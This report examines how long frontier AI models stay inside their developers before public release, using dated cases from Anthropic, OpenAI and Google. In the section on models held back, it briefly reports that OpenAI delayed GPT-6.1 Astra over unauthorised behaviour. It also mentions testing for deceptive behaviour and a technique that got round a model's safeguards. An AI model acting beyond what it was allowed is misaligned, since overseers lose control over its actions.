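# Unreleased AI models and the gap between the public and the internal frontier

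## What the public and internal frontiers are

From 24 February 2026, staff at the AI company Anthropic could use a new language model, Claude Mythos Preview, for their daily work. The public could not buy it, and paying customers had Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, its published account of the model's abilities and risks, describes the model as "significantly more capable" than Opus 4.6. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also appears to have used a version of its model GPT-5.5 internally before selling it.

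The public frontier is the strongest capability that outsiders can obtain through a generally available model on a given date. The internal frontier is the strongest capability that any developer has inside the company on the same date. The internal frontier is always at least as high as the public one, because developers can also use the models they release. The size of the gap is much harder to know, since nearly all public comparisons of AI developers are based on models that outsiders can use.

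### From training to release

The first stage of building a model is pretraining. Developers use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, over weeks or months, to train the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). This produces a base model, which has absorbed a broad range of information but does not yet behave like a product.

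Post-training is the further training that turns the base model into something people can work with. Developers train the model on chosen examples, reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, run tests, and repeat the process until they are satisfied with the results. This leaves a company with many versions of the same model. Anthropic takes "snapshots" at various points in training and keeps a "helpful only" version without safeguards. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and access rules that stop a product from using capabilities its underlying model has.

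Before Anthropic let staff widely use an early version of Mythos Preview, it spent 24 hours on an alignment review to check whether the model might do damage when interacting with the company's own systems. Anthropic had not held such a review period for any earlier model.

The next stage is internal deployment, the use of a model for real work, as distinct from testing, inside the company that built it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, count a system as internally deployed only if the developer reserves it for itself. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that this leaves out models that staff use for sensitive work but customers can also buy. They prefer to call the reserved models "unreleased". Their approach is better for dating internal deployment, which starts when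 staff start working with the model and doesn't stop when the model goes on sale. But their own definition is narrow in another way, because it covers only work that shapes the developer's AI research or its core infrastructure. It leaves out other real work, such as helping the legal department.

It can be unclear when internal deployment starts. Late in training, Anthropic gave staff several snapshots of Opus 4.6 "for provisional internal use and evaluation", according to the model's system card, as quoted by Pistillo, and more people used them over time. This was presumably both testing and use. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, see a legal problem in the same ambiguity, because a rule that exempts "research" and covers "deployment" may miss a system that a company already relies on. The ambiguity also makes some starting dates judgement calls when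 measuring delays. Mythos Preview has a firm starting date only because Anthropic chose to publish it.

Outside safety testing often overlaps with internal use. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to government organisations and other groups, which tested it for cyber risks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and help with weapons of mass destruction. After that, a developer may grant restricted access, which lets chosen outside organisations use the model before or instead of general release. Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* reports that Mythos Preview went to roughly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Anthropic limited them to cybersecurity work. The last stage is general release, when any paying customer or member of the public can use the model. Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to make Mythos Preview generally available.

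Outsiders usually first learn details about a model near the end of this sequence. Developers tend to inform the public about a system's capabilities when they deploy it externally or shortly afterwards, as Stix and colleagues note, and it is unclear whether they assess internal systems in the same way. Anthropic officially announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, with restricted access. The name had already leaked in late March, when a misconfigured publishing system at Anthropic exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). Staff had by then been using the model for about a month. Outsiders sometimes hear of a model even earlier in its development. The same article reported that an OpenAI model codenamed "Spud" had finished pretraining, and in April OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it to journalists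 as "a new pre-train". Such reports reveal that a model exists but give outsiders little basis for judging how good it is.

### Release lag, capability gap and lead

The claim that a company is "six months ahead of what it shows" could mean several different things.

The release lag is the time from the start of a model's internal deployment to its general release. The capability gap is how much stronger the internal frontier is than the public frontier on a given date. A lead is how much earlier one developer reaches a given capability than another.

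Alder and Birch are two invented companies. At the start of the year, the best model on sale anywhere scores 150 on a capability index, and neither company has a better unreleased model. Then the following happens.

| Date | Event | Public frontier | Internal frontier | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Alder's staff start using a model that scores 160 | 150 | 160 | 10 points |
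| 1 May | Birch's staff start using a model that scores 160 | 150 | 160 | 10 points |
| 15 May | Alder's staff start using a newer model that scores 166 | 150 | 166 | 16 points |
| 1 June | Both companies put their 160 models on sale | 160 | 166 | 6 points |

Alder's release lag for its 160 model is five months, and Birch's is one month. Alder reached the 160 level internally four months before Birch did, so its true lead was four months. A customer who goes by release dates sees a tie, a measured lead of zero. Birch's arrival at 160 on 1 May didn't change the capability gap, although it mattered a great deal to the race between the two companies. The release on 1 June narrowed the gap but didn't close it, because Alder had advanced further by then.

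People often convert a capability gap into months of public progress. If the public frontier rises by 14 points a year, a 10-point gap equals about eight and a half months (10 divided by 14, times 12). This adds to the confusion because the result is different from both Alder's release lag and its lead over Birch.

Some models are never released, so they have no release lag, but they can still maintain the capability gap for as long as staff use them. This may become more common. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports what researchers expected AI companies to do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public deployment. The group is small and these are forecasts, but they come from people who know the field.

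### What benchmarks, indices and time horizons measure

Measuring either frontier requires a way to score models. The basic tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. FrontierMath, for example, consists of hard mathematics problems. A benchmark is useful only within a range of model ability. Once the best models get nearly everything right, their scores are too close to separate them.

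A capability index gets round this by combining many benchmarks. The one that matters most for what follows is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, which gives each model a single score. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* page lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. No model has taken every test, and the method is built for exactly that situation. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares the problem to ranking students who sat different exams: if you can work out how hard each exam was, you can compare the students anyway. The statistical model, which Ho and colleagues set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), places models and benchmarks on one scale. In simplified form,

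expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. If a is 0.1 and the model stands 10 points above the benchmark, the expected score is about 73%. The computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results at once.

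Epoch AI set the scale of its capabilities index arbitrarily, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, and each score has a margin of error. For example, OpenAI's o1 scores 142.7 in Epoch AI's table of frontier models, with a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7. The frontier in that table has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

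A more concrete measure is the time horizon, which describes how long a task a model can complete. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025). METR timed human experts on a collection of tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and ran AI models on the same tasks, around eight times per task according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. It then fitted a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time the humans needed. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. For OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, it was around 110 minutes, meaning that o3 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long, regardless of how long o3 itself took.

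None of these methods requires a model to be on sale, but public rankings normally include only released models, mostly because of access. An outside group must either run the model itself or rely on scores the developer chooses to publish. Epoch AI gives a model an ECI score only if it has at least four benchmark results, according to its *FAQ*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers "public frontier AI models" and warns that a measurement may come some time after release or not at all. Some models also become unavailable after release, which is partly why METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of 33 models when it moved to a larger set of tasks.

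Epoch's frontier table places each model at its release date. For o1 that is 17 December 2024, when outsiders could obtain that level of capability. The table has no column for when OpenAI's own staff first had that capability.

There are exceptions. METR and Epoch AI both tested Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced it. A developer can also run the methods itself. Anthropic has built its own version of the ECI from hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and warns that its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. It also found few benchmarks hard enough to measure a model as strong as Mythos Preview precisely, so the margin of error on that model's score was large. So even with full access, measurement tends to be weakest at the internal frontier, where outsiders most want it.

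### Three meanings of "unreleased"

In the plainest sense, an unreleased model is a finished or nearly finished model that staff already use for real work. Mythos Preview was one in March 2026. A model like this clearly counts towards the internal frontier, and it has a release lag if the developer later sells it.

The word also covers experimental versions that nobody meant to sell in that form. These include the "helpful only" versions and probably the model with which OpenAI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which Bengio and colleagues describe as "unreleased, experimental". A company may also keep a large base model unreleased for commercial reasons. One researcher told Field and colleagues that companies will train such a model, keep it, and "distill" it into the cheaper ones they sell by training a smaller model on the larger one's outputs.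 An experimental version may be far stronger than any product in one field but not much use elsewhere, so a single spectacular result is weak evidence about the overall capability gap.

Finally, there are checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. In March 2026, "Spud" was a base model that presumably still needed further training. A checkpoint shows that a model is on the way, but including it in the internal frontier before staff can do real work with it overstates the capability the company can use.

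Reports of unreleased models often don't specify what kind of model they mean. On 24 November 2026 the news site Axios, citing more than two dozen people with knowledge of the companies' internal debates, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold unreleased models much more capable than those they sell. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean muy peligrosos para lanzarlos* (2026) relays the story. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) distinguishes these models from GPT-6.2, which OpenAI had released a week earlier. But "much more capable" could describe a model in daily use, an experiment or a checkpoint, and the size of the capability gap depends on which it is. Exame also reports that a "research version" of Claude helped the mathematician Levent Alpöge with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that term could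 likewise mean any of the three.

The first questions are how long developers have kept models internal, how much stronger those models were than anything on sale, and how unequal release lags affect estimates of who is ahead. The harder questions come next: whether the capability gap matters more once AI speeds up AI research, whether hidden capability undermines the hope that many AI systems will balance one another, what outsiders can find out, and whether developers should hold strong models back at all.

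## How long models stay inside before release

OpenAI took ten months or nine days to release o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, depending on where you start counting. *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post by Buck and Anders from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, counts ten months from November 2023, by which time an OpenAI system called Q* existed, to o1's release in September 2024. The nine days run from 3 September 2024, when METR got access to o1-preview, the first version OpenAI sold, to its launch on 12 September, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by the blogger miclchen.

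The interval also depends on which release date marks its end. Epoch AI's frontier table dates o1 to 17 December 2024, three months after the preview. Counting from Q* to that date gives thirteen months.

### Where to start counting

The end of pretraining is the earliest of the usual starting points for measuring how long a model stays internal. Counting from then includes the months of post-training, when staff had little they could work with. The release lag starts at first internal use, the date that matters most for working out what a company can do that its customers can't. Developers almost never publish that date.

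The first outside test is much easier to date, because system cards and testers' reports often mention it. But its timing depends on when the developer invited testers, which could be early in post-training or a week before launch. The announcement usually comes later. Counting from the announcement measures how long people knew about a model but couldn't use it, which can be a short time even if staff had been using the model for months.

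For GPT-4, the time to release is about seven months whether it is counted from the end of pretraining or from the start of outside testing. Buck and Anders report that OpenAI finished pretraining the model about that long before its release in March 2023, and OpenAI started recruiting outside experts to probe it in August 2022. By 2025, outside testing started much closer to launch. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 four weeks before release, and that date can't be used to infer when pretraining ended.

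### The dated cases

The table lists the cases with usable dates, some counted from more than one starting point. The dates for outside testing come from miclchen, who had Claude Opus 4.6 collect them from public documents and then spot-checked them, so a few errors may remain.

| Model | Counting from | Counting to | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, about August 2022 | Release, March 2023 | About 7 months |
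| o1 | Q* in existence, November 2023 | Release of the preview, September 2024 | About 10 months |
| o1-preview | METR's access, 3 September 2024 | Release, 12 September 2024 | 9 days |
| GPT-4o | Outside testing, early March 2024 | Release, 13 May 2024 | About 2.5 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Training, January to April 2024 | Release, June or October 2024 | 2 to 9 months |
| GPT-5 | METR's access, 10 July 2025 | Release, 7 August 2025 | 4 weeks |
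| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK government testers' access, 22 September 2025 | Release, 29 September 2025 | 7 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK government testing, 13 November 2025 | Release, 24 November 2025 | 11 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research's first checkpoint, 24 January 2026 | Release, 5 February 2026 | 12 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use, 24 February 2026 | Announcement and restricted access, 7 April 2026 | 6 weeks |
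| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use, 24 February 2026 | No general release | No finished lag |
| GPT-5.5 | Outside biosecurity testing, 2 April 2026 | Release, later in April 2026 | At most 4 weeks |
| GPT-5.6 | Restricted access, June 2026 | General release, July 2026 | Some weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | Training runs in progress, 20 July 2026 | Start of release, 3 September 2026 | At least 45 days |
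| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's first warning about its abilities, 7 August 2026 | Start of release, 3 September 2026 | 27 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Decision to hold it back, 28 September 2026 | Unreleased on 1 December 2026 | 9 weeks so far |

None of these rows gives a complete release lag, from first internal use to general release. Mythos Preview has a published date for first internal use but has had no general release. For the models that were released to the public, developers haven't said when staff started using them. The rest of this section's discussion of release lags therefore relies on proxies that measure different things.

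A developer's passing remark may not establish how long a model was held before release, as with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that "Sonnet's training was conducted 9-12 months ago", which means some time between January and April 2024. But Anthropic had released two versions under that name. The gap between training and release was two to five months if he meant the June version, or six to nine months if he meant the October version. He also didn't specify whether "training" included post-training. If he meant only pretraining, Anthropic may have had a usable model for much less time than either range suggests.

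**Mythos Preview** is the best-documented case. It was available internally from 24 February and announced six weeks later, on 7 April. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, likewise puts internal availability at "at least six weeks" before the announcement. Buck and Anders write in a footnote that Anthropic published evaluation results one month after internal deployment, which fits the March leak better. The Decoder reported that the leaked drafts announced the end of the model's training. Anthropic confirmed at the time that select customers were already testing the model, so its use before the announcement was not purely internal.

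Mythos Preview itself never went on sale. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, a later model with safeguards, and its sibling Claude Mythos 5 dates from June 2026. If Fable 5 gave customers roughly the capability that Mythos Preview had given staff, customers waited between three and four months for that level of capability.

Customers also temporarily lost access to models after release. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 model family and Work tool*, the US government issued an emergency export control directive after learning of a technique that could get round Fable 5's safeguards. The directive barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees without US citizenship, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users. A suspension like this can lower the public frontier, which a table of release dates doesn't show.

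For **GPT-6 Astra**, the earliest date comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which charts the computing power used for different classes of model over the summer. Experiments on Astra-class models were under way between 20 July and 6 August, although most of that computing power went into testing new safety and security measures. Training may have started well before 20 July, so 45 days is a minimum for the time between the start of training and release. The release lag can't be calculated, because it runs from the day staff first used Astra for real work, which OpenAI hasn't published. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) implies there was such a day, since it says Astra-class models now have to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use.

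The public first learned of Astra's cyber abilities on 7 August. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the level in its risk framework for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level, and two days later it began the release. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, and paying users and developers were to follow within days. On a strict definition of general release, the end date is therefore a few days later than the one in the table.

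It is also unclear how long the newest models were used internally before release. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* mentions that many employees use Sol as their default model, and the system card has a section on internal deployment. The blogger thezvi's account of that section, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says OpenAI had been using the models internally under controls similar to the external ones, but gives no starting date. For GPT-5.5, Mint's *GPT-5.5 launched* reports that an internal version helped find a new proof about Ramsey numbers, a topic in combinatorics. OpenAI was therefore getting research-level work from the model before release, but how long before is unknown.

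### Models that never come out

An average over released models leaves out every model that is still unreleased, and those tend to have the longest waits. Statisticians call such unfinished cases censored. For example, when a medical trial ends, researchers know that the patients still alive have survived at least until then, but not how long they will live.

Suppose a developer has put five models into internal use. It released three of them, after one, three and five months. The other two are still unreleased, one after two months and the other after eight. The released models waited three months on average, but that average excludes the model that has already waited eight months.

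The usual correction, the Kaplan–Meier method, goes through the releases in order and asks how many models had waited at least that long.

- At one month, five models were waiting and one came out, so 4/5 remained inside.
- At three months, three models had waited that long and one came out. The estimated share still inside falls to 4/5 × 2/3, or about 53%.
- At five months, two were waiting and one came out, so the share falls to about 27%.

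The share still inside drops below half only at five months. So the typical wait in this example is five months, not three.

Nobody can run this calculation on the real cases, because it needs the date each model was first used internally. Even with those dates, the result would probably be too short. The method assumes that unfinished cases differ from finished ones only in having had less time, but developers don't choose at random which models to hold back. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its capabilities, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behavior.

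Accounts differ on what happened to GPT-6.1 Astra. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 28 September 2026 it was delaying the model. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained that it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* describes a choice not to release it. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*, which relays the Wall Street Journal, says OpenAI cancelled a launch planned for October and kept the underlying model for further training towards later GPT-6 models. Infobae reports that on 18 November OpenAI itself listed GPT-6.1 Astra among the models it had held back because they needed more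 time.

The distinction matters for measuring delays, because only a delayed model will eventually have a complete lag to measure. A third possibility is that GPT-6.1 Astra came out under another name. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after deciding to hold 6.1 back. The Journal's account makes it plausible that OpenAI trained 6.2 from the same base, though its launch post doesn't settle this. If it did, the wait for 6.1 arguably ended with that release.

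Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro in 2026, according to an October report in United Daily News. Its lag before release has no end date yet, and the start date is unknown. The "research version" of Claude behind the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis is also unreleased, as is an OpenAI model that, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, helped produce proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems. Companies may have other models that outsiders have never heard of, as Google did before 2023.

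Selection can also make the wait look longer. People remember GPT-4 and o1 as examples because the waits were long and the models turned out to matter. Many routine updates were presumably released within weeks of first internal use, and nobody wrote posts about when they finished training. Any single average is unreliable because missing cases push the apparent wait down while famous ones push it up.

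### Has competition shortened the wait?

Buck and Anders think so, and they also conclude that people inside AI companies now learn little about new capabilities before everyone else does. Buck, who drafted their post, starts by imagining two ways of learning more: a job at a frontier AI company, or a crystal ball that shows him what he would know some months from now. He guesses that the crystal ball would have to see 2.5 months ahead to be as useful as the job, which is close to the median answer from the company staff he asked.

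That figure covers everything useful an employee might learn, so it is not an estimate of the release lag. Buck considers knowledge of safety methods the most important part, and he thinks employees have hardly any head start on model capabilities. Companies release models soon after they finish training and evaluating them, because rivals are close behind, and OpenAI probably can no longer hold back its best model for seven months. Employees see only their own company's models and have to rely on rumours about the rest. They can also misjudge their own models, as when ChatGPT's success surprised the people who built it.

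Only the rows for outside testing allow a roughly fair comparison over time. GPT-4's outside testers started signing up about seven months before release, and GPT-4o's had access about two and a half months before. In all six cases from o1-preview in September 2024 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the period was four weeks or less, and in three of the four from autumn 2025 onwards it was under two weeks.

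There are other signs of haste. Anthropic described the arrangement for testing Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice". Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such evaluations. Among the precisely dated cases, only GPT-5 had that much time between first access and release, and METR's work on it took three weeks.

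The last stage before release has become shorter, and competition is a sensible explanation, but the release lag may not have shortened. A company could use a model internally for four months and invite testers in the final week, and the table would show seven days. The early figures also cover a different kind of testing. OpenAI was recruiting individual experts to explore GPT-4 with few established methods, while METR and the UK's AI Security Institute now arrive with tests ready to run.

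Buck and Anders' own comparison has a similar weakness. They count GPT-4 from the end of pretraining and o1 from the first known existence of Q*, but they judge today's models by how quickly companies release them after finishing training and evaluation. Some of the shortening comes from this change in starting point. A model released the day after its last evaluation might still have finished pretraining seven months earlier. Testing the claim properly would require the date pretraining ended for several recent models, but the table gives that date only for GPT-4.

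Their conclusion about knowledge is better supported than their conclusion about release, because outsiders can learn what a model does without being able to use it. Anthropic published results for Mythos Preview six weeks after its staff got access, but still didn't sell the model. OpenAI published findings about Astra more quickly. Its 7 August post describes evaluations from "the past few days" and a conclusion the company had reached the night before. Employees perhaps knew about that particular finding a few days before the public did.

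But competition doesn't explain those two disclosures very well. Both companies published because they considered the models dangerous, and they could have stayed silent. The models that Axios described in November 2026 fit this argument less well. Outsiders heard that they were much more capable than anything on sale, but learned far less than they would have from test results.

### Did safety work lengthen it again in 2026?

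GPT-5.6 is the clearest example of a longer wait. OpenAI had the model ready in June 2026 but delayed the wider rollout at the request of the US government, which wanted more time for national security reviews. General release came in July, after weeks of restricted access, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 as ChatGPT takes on your entire workday*. A delay after a model is ready adds to the release lag, because staff can keep using the model while the public waits.

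It is harder to tell how long Astra stayed internal before release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company delayed parts of the model's development and release over "the past several weeks" while it strengthened protections. The delays included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training that rewards good outputs, on the latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that many Astra workloads were still on hold on 18 August, along with the company's largest planned training run, which was for future versions of Astra. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August.

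The two-week pause is a little under a third of the 45 days between the first known training runs and release. It may not have delayed the launch by the full two weeks, since some work continued under stricter controls. It also may not have lengthened the release lag, because a pause in training delays the model for both staff and customers.

Much of the safety work of 2026 came before staff started using the models, so it didn't lengthen the lag between first internal use and general release. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, which pushes back both dates together. OpenAI's pause in training and evaluating its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October, probably had a similar effect for models that staff weren't yet using. A review before internal use, like Anthropic's 24-hour review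 of Mythos Preview, can shorten the lag if the release date doesn't change, because staff start using the model later.

Holding one model back also doesn't stop work on the others. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra on 7 August, computing power for Astra-class training fell by a further 59.2%. Computing power for other classes rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the reduction. OpenAI takes this as a sign that researchers moved their work to less restricted models.

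Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay may have been the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. That applies only to slowing development, since Anthropic had already kept Mythos Preview off the market in April, citing cyber risk, although the leaked drafts also describe it as very expensive to run.

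Many other models seem to have come out on a normal schedule. Opus 4.6 came out in early 2026, twelve days after Apollo's first checkpoint, and GPT-5.5 came out at most four weeks after its biosecurity tests. OpenAI's list of releases shows GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. The company released GPT-6.1 Sol the day after it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra by only 75 days.

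Safety concerns, including the government's, seem to have lengthened the wait before release in 2026, but mainly for a few of the most capable models. The evidence is four models from two companies within eight months: Mythos Preview, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra. Two of them never reached general release in their original form, and none has known dates for both first internal use and general release. Developers could replace most of this guesswork by stating in just a handful of system cards when staff started using the model.

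The next models may never have a public release date. Daily Sabah, citing Axios, reports that staff at both companies have discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only. Business Today describes another option: offering the strongest systems only through business, scientific and mathematical applications that expose part of what they can do. Neither company had announced such a policy by 24 November.

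## Google's unreleased language and image models, 2020 to 2022

Google withheld strong language and image models from the public for about three years before it opened a chatbot to general users in 2023. Between January 2020 and June 2022, Google and DeepMind, a London AI laboratory with the same parent company, announced six models whose reported results looked as good as or better than those of anything the public could use. Outsiders could not use any of the six on the day it was announced. The table gives each model's size in parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns during training.

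| Model | Purpose | Announced | Parameters | First outside access, up to spring 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meena | Conversation | January 2020 | 2.6 billion | None |
| LaMDA | Conversation | May 2021 | 137 billion | Small groups, August 2022 |
| Gopher | General text | December 2021 | 280 billion | None |
| PaLM | General text | April 2022 | 540 billion | Selected developers, smaller version, March 2023 |
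| Imagen | Pictures from text | May 2022 | About 2 billion in its main image generator | Narrow demonstrations, from late 2022 |
| Parti | Pictures from text | June 2022 | 20 billion | None |

### Meena and LaMDA

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) tested Meena by collecting about 100 conversations with each of several chatbots. Crowd workers judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. The final score was the average of the percentage of replies that made sense and the percentage that were specific. Specificity matters because a program that answers every question with "I don't know" makes sense 70% of the time but is never specific, so it scores only 35%.

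Meena scored 79%, compared with 86% for people talking to each other and 56% for Mitsuku and Cleverbot, two chatbots that anyone could use online. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the other chatbots. The researchers used the free web version of Mitsuku rather than the version that had won prizes for humanlike conversation, and they had to write part of the software for Microsoft's DialoGPT themselves because Microsoft hadn't released it. Meena also benefited from better settings for choosing replies and a rule against repetition, but it scored 72% without them, still well above the other chatbots.

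Google didn't offer a public demonstration of Meena. Adiwardana and Luong (2020), in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, cited unsolved problems with safety and bias, and wrote that Google might make the model available to researchers in the coming months, but it never did. MIT Technology Review wrote in *Google says its new chatbot Meena is the best in the world* that the caution was probably wise, noting that Microsoft's chatbot Tay had started producing racist and misogynistic abuse within hours of its release in 2016.

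Google published transcripts of Meena's conversations, and Facebook soon used them to evaluate BlenderBot, a chatbot it released in April 2020 for anyone to download. Facebook's researchers showed people conversations from both systems and reported that most preferred BlenderBot. Facebook was testing its own product, as Google had, but the result suggests that Meena's lead lasted about three months.

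LaMDA was a much larger successor. Google presented it at its annual developer conference on 18 May 2021, where it held one conversation as the planet Pluto and another as a paper aeroplane, according to Tech Brew's *Google I/O included a conversation with Pluto* (2021). 9to5Google noted that LaMDA was not part of any product at the time. Google (2021) said it hoped to use LaMDA's conversational features in Assistant, Search and Workspace.

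Eight months later, *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) gave the technical details. The model drafts a reply, looks up the draft's claims with a search tool, and then rewrites the draft. In one example, the model first wrote that the Australian sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired Joan Miró. This was almost certainly false, since Miró's career was ending when Gascoigne first exhibited. After two searches, the model replaced the claim with one it found in a source.

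With this method, 73.2% of LaMDA's replies that made factual claims could be traced to known sources. When the researchers had LaMDA play Mount Everest for educational purposes, about 30% of its replies contained facts with no known source. Google Research's *LaMDA* (2022) called the system a recipe for later products, not the final version, and described the work on measuring safety as "very early".

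The LaMDA paper's main results compare the model with its own untuned version and with crowd workers, but not with any chatbot the public could use, so it is hard to say how far ahead it was. LaMDA was clearly much better than the untuned model. When playing the role of Mount Everest, it gave helpful answers 65% of the time, compared with 18% for the untuned model. The common belief that Google had the world's best chatbot in 2021 rests mostly on demonstrations that Google chose.

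Google first let outsiders try LaMDA in August 2022, 15 months after unveiling it. It opened an app called AI Test Kitchen to small groups in the United States, who could ask the model to describe an imaginary place, break a goal into smaller steps, or talk about dogs. These tasks covered only a small part of what LaMDA could do.

### Gopher, PaLM and the image models

The evidence for a capability gap is stronger for Gopher, because DeepMind tested it against models that other companies sold. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) compared Gopher with the best published results from other language models on 124 tasks, and Gopher did better on 100 of them. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0%, while GPT-3, which OpenAI was selling to developers, scored 43.9%.

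Gopher's gains were uneven, and it was much better at recalling knowledge than at reasoning. It scored 71.6% on a reading test for high-school students, compared with 46.8% for GPT-3. On high-school mathematics it scored only 23.7%, slightly below random guessing and below the best earlier language model.

DeepMind limited Gopher to its own researchers and said it would not release the model publicly. It warned against building applications on Gopher without more work on safety and fairness. In tests, the model reproduced stereotypes about men's and women's jobs and tended to respond to toxic prompts with toxic text.

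PaLM was bigger still, with up to 540 billion parameters, according to *Survey of different Large Language Model Architectures* (2024). Google reported in April 2022 that PaLM beat earlier large models on 28 of 29 English-language tasks when given only a few examples of each. Besides GPT-3, those earlier models included Gopher and LaMDA, so Google was partly comparing PaLM with other models that outsiders couldn't use.

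A month later Google announced Imagen, which makes pictures from written descriptions. The usual automatic score for such models, FID, compares the statistical features of generated and real pictures, and a lower score means a closer match. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022) reports that Imagen scored 7.27 on a standard collection of photographs, a record. In side-by-side comparisons, people also preferred Imagen's pictures to those of other systems, including OpenAI's DALL-E 2. The Google team had compiled the descriptions used in these comparisons, which may have helped Imagen.

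Google's Parti broke Imagen's record a month later, in June, with a score of 7.23, according to *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), but the difference of 0.04 is too small to mean much. Google released neither model, citing possible misuse and social bias.

The gap between Imagen and what the public could use was in one way larger than the comparison with DALL-E 2 suggests, because DALL-E 2 still had a waiting list in May 2022. But anyone could download Stable Diffusion from August, and OpenAI dropped the waiting list for DALL-E 2 in September. Stable Diffusion came from a line of research called latent diffusion, and Imagen had beaten an earlier latent diffusion model in the side-by-side comparison. Millions of people used Stable Diffusion because it was available to them.

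### Why Google held the models back

Google's public reasons for not releasing these models barely changed over these years. It cited the risk of offensive or biased output, misuse and false statements. In its announcement of LaMDA, Google wrote that even a model trained on carefully checked text could be put to harmful use.

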